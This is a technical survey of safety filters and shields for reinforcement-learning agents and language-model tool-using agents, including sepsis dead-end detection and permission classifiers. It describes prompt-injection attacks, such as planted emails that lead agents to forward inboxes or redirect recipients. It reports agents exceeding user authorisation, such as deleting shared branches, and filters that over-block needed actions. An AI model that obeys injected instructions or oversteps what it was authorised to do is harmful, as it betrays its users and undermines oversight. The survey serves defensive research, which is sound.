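A neural network that interprets camera pictures will sometimes be wrong. Blocking an action whenever there is doubt isn't a safe default for the robot, because it may need that action to avoid harm. Suppose the robot always chooses correctly, but the filter mistakes the Crossing for the Ledge once in 100 trips. On that trip, the filter replaces going fast with waiting, and the train hits the robot. The filter causes one failure in 100 deliveries that would otherwise all have succeeded, and the average return drops from 9 to 8.91.

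The opposite error is equally harmful. A filter that mistakes the Ledge for the Crossing replaces going slow with going fast and drives the robot off the ledge.

Tracking the set of possible states often doesn't help when the agent misreads what it sees. If every state can produce every picture, even very rarely, no picture rules out a state. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) found that set-based shields can be too conservative to use for this reason. Their own method uses the perception system's error rates, estimated from labelled pictures, and assumes that the designer knows how actions change the state.

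For each state and each possible reading, they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval. This is a range that contains the true rate with at least the chosen confidence, whatever that rate is. If the network misreads none of n pictures, the range for the error rate runs from 0 to

$$1 - \left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/n}$$

where 1 − α is the confidence. After 300 pictures without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Bringing this limit below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,700 pictures without an error. If all the ranges have to be right at once, each needs a higher confidence and therefore more data.

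The probability of being in each state then also becomes a range. Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states, which can stand for the Crossing and the Ledge. Before the picture arrives, the probability of being at the Crossing is between 0.4 and 0.6. The picture has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 at the Crossing and between 0.2 and 0.4 at the Ledge. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of being at the Crossing is between

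$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.87$$

The shield allows an action if its worst-case probability of being safe is at least a set threshold. Going fast is safe only at the Crossing, so its worst-case probability is 0.54. Waiting and going slow are safe only at the Ledge, so theirs is 0.13. The shield therefore allows only going fast at a threshold of 0.5 and blocks every action at 0.6, even though the robot has to do something and going fast is its best chance. A designer who raises the threshold to be more careful also needs a rule for when no action passes, such as taking the one with the highest worst-case probability of being safe.

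With the chosen confidence, the ranges contain the true error rates. If they do, each action the shield allows is safe with at least the threshold probability, given the history so far. This guarantee applies to each step separately, so the risk accumulates over many steps. If the steps were independent, a threshold of 0.99 would guarantee only a 37 per cent chance that 100 actions in a row were all safe.

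Computing the exact range of probabilities quickly becomes impractical over many steps. Scarbro and Mangal instead use linear programming to compute a slightly larger range. Using this range may block extra actions, but it never allows one that the exact calculation would block. They tested the method on four tasks, including using a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. It worked on the smaller models but was too slow for the largest. A version based on sampling needs less computation and scaled further, but it can't guarantee that it blocks every action the exact calculation would block.

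*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) has the network output a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. If the set contains both the Ledge and the Crossing, no action is allowed here either. The method also assumes that the agent meets states in the same proportions as in the labelled data, but Scarbro and Mangal point out that a change of policy can alter these proportions. Their error rates for each state don't depend on the proportions, but can still be wrong if, for example, fog makes the camera less reliable than it was when the data were collected.

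### Falsified observations

An attacker who can falsify the filter's observations can do more damage than random errors, because the attacker can choose when to strike. If the attacker makes the Crossing look like the Ledge, the filter blocks the robot's only safe action. Kujur's tests, described in the section on global bans, suggest how serious well-chosen removals can be. But the adversary in those tests removed actions directly, and an attacker who can only falsify observations may have less control.

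The methods for misread states also apply to attacks, as long as the model includes everything the attacker can do. Scarbro and Mangal let the error rates vary within their ranges at every step, so the guarantee holds even if an opponent picks the worst values each time. But the ranges come from ordinary pictures, so they don't cover an attacker who can make the network wrong every time. If the designer widens them to cover such an attacker, the picture no longer carries any information. A shield that tracks possible states stays safe only if its list of possible observations includes the false ones.

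The best defence is information that the attacker can't change. If going slow always takes the robot to the Crossing, the robot can tell where it is from its record of its own moves, whatever the camera shows. A picture that doesn't fit any of the possible states is a sign of a fault or an attack, and the filter should then rely on the record of moves. Without a second source, the designer has to keep the agent out of places where a false picture would be fatal. For the robot, this means waiting at the Ledge or finding another route.

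### Shields for a range of possible models

Even when a filter has access to the true state, the probability of each outcome may be unknown. Suppose the robot has a 5 per cent chance of tipping over when it goes slow at the Ledge, but the designer doesn't know this. Ten trials will pass without an accident about 60 per cent of the time, and a shield that relies on the observed rate will then treat going slow as perfectly safe.

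*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for every transition probability and assumes the worst values within these ranges. If 𝒫(s, a) is the set of transition probabilities that fit the ranges, the lowest failure probability that the agent can guarantee from a state s that is not a failure state is

$$\beta(s) = \min_a\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\beta(s')$$

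with β equal to 1 in failure states. The shield then stores the remaining risk budget as part of the state, as in the previous section, and checks it against the worst case.

Suppose the robot has a risk budget of 2 per cent and the chance of tipping over is the only unknown. After 100 trials without an accident, that chance could still be as high as 3.6 per cent, so the shield lets the robot attempt the delivery on only about 55 per cent of runs. After 200 trials without an accident, it could be at most 1.8 per cent, which is within the budget, so the robot may attempt the delivery every time.

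The guarantee holds at the chosen confidence level if the trials come from the environment in which the agent will work. It also requires knowing which transitions are possible, because no number of trials can prove that an event never happens. Without that knowledge, the designer can assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. If the minimum is 1 per cent, about 370 trials without an accident are enough to rule out accidents at 95 per cent confidence.

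The paper's experiments used a media-streaming buffer, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. The robust shields met the safety requirement wherever they could be computed. Shields based on observed rates earned high rewards but often violated the requirement when there were few samples. The robust shields earned less with few samples, but came close to the reward under a fully known model as the number of samples increased. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples gave ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

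The safety measurements are weaker evidence than the proof, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. A policy that fails one time in ten would pass 15 in a row about a fifth of the time. The samples also came from a simulator, where the agent could try fatal actions without causing real harm.

### Updating the shield during learning

Without a simulator, the agent has to collect the data on the real machine. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts with a cautious shield and recomputes it every 1,000 episodes from the transitions observed so far. In the default version, the shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with a worst-case probability of at least 95 per cent. If no action meets that threshold, the shield allows the safest action and any other whose probability is within one percentage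 point of it, so the agent can always act.

A shield that starts out cautious can stay that way permanently, because it blocks actions it has too little data about, and blocking them keeps the data scarce. To avoid this, the method lets the agent ignore the shield on 5 per cent of steps and pick at random from all actions. The delivery robot would then take a fatal action on 2.5 per cent of its visits to the Ledge. An agent that explored only permitted actions missed better routes in two of the paper's five test environments.

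The method assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible. Its default method for estimating the ranges has no statistical guarantee, and the shield does not track the risk the agent has already taken. On average over 100 training runs, the final policies were unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes in an aircraft collision-avoidance task and in 0 to 4.5 per cent in the other four tasks.

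Results in two of the environments depended heavily on how far the shield looks ahead. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. In "gravity", it earns rewards by passing close to a gravity well without being dragged in. Each cell gives the final reward and the share of unsafe episodes.

| Steps looked ahead | Crossroads | Gravity |
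|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57, 40.1% | 24.61, 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57, 40.1% | 19.36, 13.2% |
| 100 | 5.12, 0.0% | 8.27, 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12, 0.0% | 1.24, 1.5% |

Each stretch of the risky road passed the test when the look-ahead was short, even though the whole road was unsafe 40% of the time. In "gravity", each increase in safety lowered the reward.

Assuming the worst case did not always make the agent safer. In the aircraft task, the agent kept returning to the first route that earned a high reward, so the ranges for that route became narrow. The shield then rated that route safer than routes the agent had hardly tried, and kept the agent on it even when a safer route might have existed.

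*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that doesn't need a list of possible transitions. It builds a model during training by merging histories that seem to lead to the same state. The shield can then block an action the agent has never tried if it resembles one that ended badly.

Merging the wrong histories recreates the problem of states that look alike. If the algorithm merged the Ledge with the Crossing after one wreck at the Ledge, it would block going fast in both places. The standard algorithm merges histories unless the data show a difference, so early in training it often treats safe actions as unsafe. Waga and colleagues merge histories only when a long matching sequence supports the merge, and they allow actions that have no record. Their shield greatly reduced undesired events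 in training, but it can't prevent the first failure of each kind because it has to learn from that failure.

### Keeping away from unfamiliar states

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* also learns a model but tries to avoid failures while collecting the data. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state and treats the model as uncertain wherever their predictions disagree. It then trains a filter entirely inside the learned model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the agent stays safe and within the region where the predictions agree, and a large penalty when the agent leaves that region. The agent collects new data under this filter, which enlarges the region, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

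The filter treats unfamiliar actions as forbidden, but unlike a rule that blocks whenever there is doubt, it learns to look ahead. If the robot had no data on going fast at the Crossing, every action there would be either fatal or unfamiliar, so an ideal filter of this kind would keep the robot on the Ledge. A filter that checked only the next step would let the robot leave the Ledge and then block its escape from the Crossing.

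The filter divides the possible actions with a straight cut and allows those on one side. A network outputs a vector u with a length between 0 and 1. Its direction sets the angle of the cut, and its length sets how much the filter blocks. If every control ranges from −1 to 1, the filter allows an action a when

$$w \cdot a \ge (2\lVert u\rVert_2 - 1)\,\lVert w\rVert_1, \qquad w = \frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert_2}$$

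With a single control, u = 0.1 allows values from −0.8 upwards, and u = 0.9 allows only those from 0.8 upwards. Some actions always remain, but they are not guaranteed to be safe. The allowed actions always form a convex set, so an obstacle straight ahead causes the same problem as it does for the continuous masks described earlier.

Safety in the real environment depends on the model being accurate wherever it is treated as certain. The model can still be inaccurate there, because networks trained on the same data can agree and be wrong.

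In simulations of a cart balancing a pole and a two-legged walker, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures than three other learning methods. On the cart task, it had at most one failure in each of ten training runs. A similar method without a filter earned more reward on both tasks. On the walker, the filtered agent's reward stopped improving, probably because the familiar region grew too slowly in the 17-dimensional state space. The failure counts don't cover the collection of the initial data the method needs to start.

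### Judging a whole manoeuvre

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid modelling the environment by judging options, which are ready-made sequences of actions such as driving to the next junction. Written rules give the probability that each single step is safe. A network called a safety critic learns the probability that the whole option will finish safely. After a step from s to s′ during option o, it moves its estimate for s towards

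$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\Big[e(s') + \big(1-e(s')\big)\,\hat{P}(\text{safe} \mid s',o)\Big]$$

where e(s′) is the probability that the option ends at s′ and P̂ is the critic's current estimate. The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by this estimate and rescales the results to add up to one. A dangerous option therefore becomes rare, but the shield excludes it completely only if its estimate is zero.

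For the delivery robot, an option that turns at the Ledge and then drives on would get an estimate of 0, although a one-step rule allows the turn. But an option that ended on the Ramp would get 1, because the critic's estimate doesn't cover what happens after the option finishes. The method can therefore still miss a dead end if the failure comes later.

The designer also has to supply the options, and each must end within a fixed number of steps. In the experiments, the safety rules were correct and the sensors had no noise. The tests used two maps of a simulated city, with ten runs each. On the smaller map, the agent had a 30 per cent chance at each step of repeating its previous action, so late braking could fail. The table gives the reduction in safety violations compared with other methods.

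| Map | Compared with | Critic learned during training | Critic trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | options without a shield | 87% | almost no violations left |
| Large | options with a Lagrange multiplier | 83% | almost no violations left |
| Small | options with a Lagrange multiplier | 80% | 99% |
| Small | options with a penalty | 79% | 99% |
| Small | one-step shield | 75% | 98% |

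The shielded agents learned to reach the goal on both maps, so the restriction did not visibly reduce their reward. On the large map, the one-step shield also led to few violations, but its agent never learned to reach the goal. The middle column is more relevant to a real machine without a simulator, because training the critic beforehand requires experience that may itself include violations.

### Finding dead ends in hospital records

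Doctors can't try harmful treatments to find out what they do, so a learning method has to rely on existing records. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, used such records to look for treatments to avoid instead of the best treatment. They define a medical dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Their rule limits how often a policy may choose a treatment according to its chance of leading there:

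$$P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) \ge \lambda \implies \pi(a \mid s) \le 1 - \lambda$$

Here P_D is the probability that treatment a leads to a dead end, and F_D is the probability that it leads directly to death. If the two add up to 80 per cent, the policy may choose the treatment at most 20 per cent of the time.

Applying the rule doesn't require a list of dead ends. Fatemi and colleagues learn an action value Q_D with a reward of −1 for death, 0 for everything else and no discounting. The probability of death under the best possible later treatment is then −Q_D(s, a), and a policy obeys the rule for every λ if

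$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

For the delivery robot at the Ledge, Q_D is −1 for going fast or turning and 0 for waiting or going slow, so the rule gives exactly the safe action set.

When outcomes are uncertain, the rule limits how often a policy may choose a risky treatment but doesn't ban it. Even if a harmless alternative exists, the policy may choose the treatment with the 80 per cent risk up to one time in five. The rule can also be impossible to follow. If a patient had only four possible treatments and each carried an 80 per cent risk, the policy could choose each with a probability of at most 0.2. Those limits add up to 0.8, but the probabilities must add up to 1.

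The data came from 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The records had 44 measurements, averaged over four-hour periods. The 25 treatment choices combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. One network summarised each patient's history as a state, a second learned Q_D, and a third learned the chance of recovery as a check. Fatemi and colleagues tested the networks on 2,942 patients whose records they had kept out of training.

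The method flagged more than 12 per cent of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent. About 33 per cent of the patients who died stayed flagged for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 per cent of survivors. The estimates began to fall sharply four to eight hours before a patient's first flag. Around that time, the treatments given scored clearly worse than the five that the networks rated safest.

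Most patients survived, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. If the 12 and 0.6 per cent rates applied to patients in the test group, the method would flag about 34 of the 282 who died and 16 of the 2,660 who survived, so nearly a third of the flagged patients would be false alarms.

A flagged patient also hasn't necessarily reached a dead end. Q_D is −1 in a true dead end, but the method raised its strongest warning at −0.25, which corresponds to an estimated 25 per cent risk of death.

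It is even harder to show that a flagged treatment caused harm. Doctors give more fluid and stronger drugs to patients who are getting worse, so these treatments would be linked to death even if they helped. In the records, doses rose sharply just as the estimates fell. Fatemi and colleagues point out that survivors and non-survivors had similar severity scores before the first flag, but the two groups may have differed in unrecorded ways. The recorded outcome also partly reflects human decisions, since "death" could mean the point when staff disconnected life support or a patient asked to stop treatment.

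Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method on another hospital's data or ask clinicians to review its warnings, and they left causal questions to later work. Ascari and colleagues have since used a similar learned probability to restrict an agent directly, but in a simulator that provides the correct safety of every step. Their critic computes this probability for the case where the current option continues, whereas Q_D is computed for the best possible treatment from then on. If the records contain few examples of good later treatment, the network must estimate its effect from little data, and it may label as lost a patient whom better treatment could have saved.

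## Restricting the tool use of language-model agents by context

An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls. Each call names a function, such as send_email, and gives its arguments, such as the recipient and the text. Ordinary software carries out the call, so a filter can check it first.

The same tool call can be necessary in one context and seriously damaging in another. An agent asked to email Alice an update has to call send_email, but if the user asked only for a summary of unread emails, that call probably means something has gone wrong. A common cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) presents a test of this problem with 50 scenarios, each with four different authorisation contexts.

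Banning an action in every context usually prevents useful work as well as damage. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) gave an office assistant 20 tasks involving files and emails. When they banned every action that changes anything, the assistant completed none of the tasks.

### What takes the place of the state

The delivery robot's position is enough to decide whether it may go fast. Whether a tool call is safe can depend on several kinds of information:

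- **The user's request.** It determines whether the agent has any reason to send or delete something.
- **The origin of the data.** Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, point out that an attacker can leave the intended tool unchanged and alter only the recipient. The call then looks legitimate unless the filter knows where the recipient's address came from.
- **Earlier calls.** Sending one email may be harmless when sending a thousand is not. *Sapien* (2026) therefore lets its rules depend on what the agent has already done.
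- **The surroundings.** Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading the same code to a public one is a leak.

This state is much harder to write down than a position because it includes what the user meant, which no sensor can measure. Requests are in ordinary language and leave a lot unsaid. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

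An attacker may also have written part of the state, such as an incoming email. A filter that reads every email can be misled, just as it could be by falsified observations, but a filter that ignores email may lack information it needs.

### Rules that depend on the task

In Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, a language model writes a new policy for each request before the agent starts work. The model receives only information that the developer trusts, such as email addresses and file names. It doesn't receive the text of incoming emails, so instructions hidden there can't influence the policy. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

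If Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy allows send_email only when the sender is Alice, the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". It forbids delete_email because the task doesn't involve deleting anything. Because the pattern only has to match part of the address, the policy would also wrongly allow a message to someone at "work.com.example.net".

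The agent completed an average of 12.0 of the 20 tasks with Conseca, compared with 14.0 without a policy. To test security, Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian tested only this one attack, and they wrote the tasks themselves.

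Conseca fixes its policy before the agent has read anything, when the exact actions required by a request such as "do what my manager's email asks" are still unknown. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) updates the policy as the agent works. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

| What the agent has just done | Effect on the policy |
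|---|---|
| Received the request | Allows only a search for Alice's email |
| Read the to-do list | Adds reading recent emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages, after approval |
| Found that the user's Slack name is "alice" | Limits Slack messages to that name, automatically |
| Read an email with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox | No change, so send_email stays blocked |

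A language model proposes each update, and a logic solver compares the old policy P with the new one, P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the update takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any update that would allow a new call needs approval, so a hidden instruction can't silently widen the agent's permissions, even if it causes the model that proposes updates to propose such a change.

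In the main tests, however, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion, to represent a careless user. The results therefore depended on how well the language model wrote the policies, not on the guarantee. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, the attacks' success rate still fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. The rate was 2.5 per cent when the policy stayed fixed after the first request, and zero when a person carefully reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6 per cent of updates needed approval.

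Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted tool calls, such as one that tricks a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product. It also needs extra model calls while the agent works. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) instead prepares rules in advance and organises them by the user's probable intent.

People can also write the rules. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. When a household robot is about to pour a liquid, for example, one rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, and stops the robot if it isn't. The robot can water a houseplant but not pour water on a laptop. Another rule, for bank transfers, requires the user to confirm any payment to someone outside the family.

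The rules stopped every hazardous household task in the test, but Wang and colleagues had written them from descriptions of those same risks. Household rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a few examples caught 71 per cent of the hazards.

For a coding agent, two of the 25 risk categories produced no programs with the requested flaw. In the other 23, the hand-written rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs the agent tried to run (91 per cent). Inspection showed that 58 of the flagged programs were harmless.

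### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

The table also includes ToolFence and *LEANGUARD* (2026), another guardrail for tool calls. The tests used different tasks and models, so the rows aren't a ranking.

| System and test | Harmful outcomes, without and with the system | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Conseca, office tasks | forwarded emails inappropriately; refused to | 14.0 and 12.0 of 20 |
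| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% and 1.0% | about the same |
| Progent, ASB (ten other scenarios) | 70.3% and 3.9% | about the same |
| AgentSpec, household tasks | 0–79%, depending on the hazard; 0% | 58.6% and 54.3% |
| ToolFence, AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max | 21.2% and 0% | 2.0 percentage points lower |
| LEANGUARD, six domains, direct attacks | 59.9% and 2.5% | 60.2% and 24.3% |

LEANGUARD stopped most direct attacks but also blocked more than half of the legitimate tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. Like the other systems that check only tool calls, it protects much less when the agent can do harm through words alone. Attacks that needed no tool call succeeded 30.2 per cent of the time, compared with 41.0 per cent without the guardrail.

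### Deciding what the user has authorised

Makers of coding agents now use a second model to decide many permissions. In Claude Code's "auto mode", fixed rules allow routine actions such as reading files, and a classifier decides whether to allow riskier ones. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous, or the output of tools, which might contain hidden instructions.

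Anthropic reports that the system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't necessarily permit the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

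Asking the user about every action may work even less well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study that gave 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each among ordinary permission requests. The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89 per cent. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. But they also became less careful as the requests accumulated, which is a reason to ask users only about a few important decisions, as Progent does.

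More information about the state improved the classifier. Anthropic let it check whether a repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. With these and other changes, its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

These checkers do much worse when an action looks ordinary but goes beyond what the user authorised. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in three products, first without and then with a statement of what the user had authorised. Each cell shows the rate without the statement, then the rate with it.

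| Product | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, 8% | 42%, 2% |
| Codex | 92%, 20–26% | 10%, 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 20% | 29%, 2% |

The samples were small, with 24, 84 and 35 unauthorised actions, but the improvement was large, and using a stronger model as the checker didn't achieve it. With the stronger model, Codex and Qwen Code missed just as many unauthorised actions. Claude Code missed fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. It therefore wrongly blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in one set, up from 23. The checkers lacked a clear description of the state, which someone still has to supply.

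### Steering to a safe alternative

Blocking a tool call is usually safe because it leaves things as they were, like waiting at the Ledge. But if an agent has taken a website offline to update it, blocking the command that would restore it is unsafe because the site stays down.

When current coding agents are refused an action, they have to find another way themselves. After a refusal, Claude Code tells the agent why and asks it to look for a safer approach. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex is likewise instructed to find a "materially safer path" or ask the user. OpenAI reports that Codex often finds a safer way.

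*Human-AI Safety* proposes computing the alternative action in advance, as a safety filter in control engineering does. The state is the AI system's internal representation of the conversation and its surroundings. In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Suggesting "a bowl" does no immediate harm, but the child may then put a metal bowl in the microwave. The filter would change the suggestion to a microwave-safe bowl.

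The calculation extends the safety value used for the car to include a person's response:

$$V(z) = \max_a \min_{h \in H(z)} \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \mathbb{E}[V(z')]\big\}$$

Here z is the internal state, a is the system's output, and h is the person's response. H(z) is the set of responses the designer considers possible, and ℓ(z) is the margin from failure. The expectation averages over what the system observes next.

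Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea, called ReGuard, in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They trained a small language model in a simulator to predict failures and choose actions that avoid them. In a driving task described entirely in text, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs, compared with 39.5 per cent for GPT-5 on its minimal thinking setting. A filter with direct access to the true state did so in 85.2 per cent.

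Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to protect other models, and compared it with a guardrail that stopped the run when it predicted an immediate crash. The second guardrail had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, although a real car would still be moving at that point. It didn't help more cars reach the goal.

ReGuard's monitor detected only 56 per cent of unsafe actions because it overestimated its own ability to recover. In a shopping task, ReGuard kept the basket within budget in seven of eight trials, the same number as GPT-4o without a special guardrail.

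In a third task, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver. It cut failures from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. When the driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent, the reduction was smaller, from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent. Pandya and colleagues had given ReGuard the correct steering action, so this task mainly tested whether it could persuade the driver.

### Which guarantees carry over

*Human-AI Safety* proves that a filter can keep the system out of its failure set whatever action the system proposes, provided that the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback policy will work, the starting state passes the monitor's check, and the person's behaviour stays within the set H(z).

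For a car, engineers can base that prediction on braking distances. Nobody has an equally reliable model of what a person will do after reading a message, or how a website will respond to an order. The designer could include every conceivable response in H(z), but the filter would then block nearly everything, because almost any advice might end badly.

Averaging over observations also weakens the result. If an action is equally likely to lead to a safety value of 10 or −1, the average is positive, although the action leads to failure half the time. A strict guarantee would have to use the worst outcome, as the car's calculation does.

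It is also uncertain which states count as failures. The theorem covers only states that the AI system recognises as possible failures, and a chatbot may not notice that it has hurt someone. People also disagree about what counts as harm. *Human-AI Safety* suggests combining general rules, common sense, users' feedback and needs inferred from their behaviour, but these sources can conflict. According to the paper, safety assurances are likely to be only statistical for the foreseeable future, so they will not rule out rare disasters.

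ReGuard has a single failure set, fixed in training. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) instead trains a robot's filter to accept constraints stated in words at run time. This makes the failure set easier to change, but the filter can also misinterpret the instruction.

Filters inside the language model have a similar limitation. *BarrierSteer* (2026) learns a boundary from examples of internal states labelled safe or unsafe, and steers the model's text generation to stay inside it. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, their filter keeps a chosen distance from the boundary of toxic text, and they illustrate it on a small model. A classifier defines that boundary, so the proof doesn't cover toxic text that the classifier labels harmless.

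If every tool call has to pass through the check, Conseca and Progent can still guarantee that no call outside the current policy runs. But neither works backwards from failure states, so a permitted call can leave the agent unable to recover from a failure. For example, a policy might let an agent delete an old backup to free up space and then update a database. If the update goes wrong, no later call can restore the data.

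## Testing whether a restriction blocks too much or too little

Most filters for real machines and software are approximations, so a designer has to find out what they wrongly block and what they wrongly allow. If the true safe action sets are known, two rates describe these errors:

$$\text{over-blocking} = \frac{\text{safe state-action pairs refused}}{\text{all safe pairs}}, \qquad \text{under-blocking} = \frac{\text{unsafe pairs allowed}}{\text{all unsafe pairs}}$$

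At the Ledge and the Crossing, the delivery robot has three safe pairs and five unsafe ones. Consider two faulty filters:

- The overcautious filter is correct at the Ledge but refuses every action at the Crossing, including going fast, and makes the robot wait there.
- The one-step filter blocks only actions that lead straight to Failure. It therefore allows turning at the Ledge, which leads to the Ramp.

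Each filter classifies seven of the eight pairs correctly, but their errors differ. The overcautious filter blocks one of the three safe pairs, while the one-step filter allows one of the five unsafe pairs.

### What the usual measures hide

For a large system, nobody knows the true set of safe actions in each state, so designers usually measure what happens in test runs. The failure rate is the share of runs that reach a failure state. The acceptance rate is the share of the agent's proposed actions that the filter leaves unchanged. The intervention rate is the share of time steps at which the filter intervenes. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) averages this rate over all test runs.

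A fourth measure is the gap between the agent's return and that of the best safe policy, which has a return of 9 in the robot example. An unrestricted agent earns 12 by driving off the ledge, so comparing with it would count the extra return from that unsafe action as a loss caused by the filter.

| Filter | What the robot tries to do | Failure rate | Acceptance rate | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
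| Correct | slow, then fast | 0% | 100% | 9 |
| Overcautious | slow, then fast | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Overcautious | wait at the Ledge | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| One-step | slow, then fast | 0% | 100% | 9 |

In the second row, the robot fails because the filter blocks its escape, but a designer who looked only at the failures might make the filter stricter. If the robot then learns to wait at the Ledge, the failure and acceptance rates become perfect, and only the return reveals the problem. None of the measures detects the fault in the one-step filter, because this robot never tries to turn.

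The same thing happened in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, where camera-based filters estimate safety from compressed summaries of the images. The planner had to steer a ball through a maze with a movable block. "Stopped" means the ball reached neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions.

| Filter's information | Hit a wall | Hit the block | Stopped | Reached the goal |
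|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 37% | 11% | 0% | 72% |
| Planner's own summary | 1% | 3% | 61% | 39% |
| Planner's summary, trained with safety labels | 0% | 1% | 68% | 32% |
| Separate summary, trained only for safety | 6% | 1% | 22% | 72% |
| True state | 3% | 0% | 22% | 74% |

The last two columns cover only the 109 of 150 runs in which the block did not cut off the goal. The filter in the third row is the best of the learned filters on collisions alone, but it reached the fewest goals.

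### Averages and rare states

Suppose the robot waits at the Ledge for so long that the Crossing makes up only 1 in 100 of the states it visits. A filter that is wrong only at the Crossing is then right 99 per cent of the time. If it wrongly blocks going fast there, it prevents every delivery.

Averages can also hide under-blocking. In the maze, the filter that used the planner's own summary accepted 1.8 per cent of all hazardous actions, close to its target of 2 per cent. But it accepted 15.3 per cent of those made hazardous by the block, because the summary left the block out. The average stayed low because walls caused most of the hazards.

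A designer should therefore report errors separately for each kind of hazard and each kind of state. It also helps to weight each wrongly blocked action by how likely the agent is to reach the state and how much return it loses there because of the block, as Kujur did for removed actions.

### A test procedure

The following order finds the most damaging errors early:

1. List the states where only one action is safe.
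2. Start the agent in those states directly, with the filter on.
3. Compare the filter with an exact solution on a small model.
4. Vary the filter's threshold.
5. Run the agent with the filter off, in simulation only.

For the robot, the list contains only the Crossing. Starting the robot there shows on the first attempt that the overcautious filter blocks too much. The one-step filter passes this check, but the designer finds its error by comparing it with the exact safe action sets.

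For a larger model, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, give a way to choose the states to test. If e(s, a) is the highest probability of staying safe after taking action a in state s, they rank each state by

$$\text{rank}(s) = \max_{a,a'}\,\big[e(s,a) - e(s,a')\big]$$

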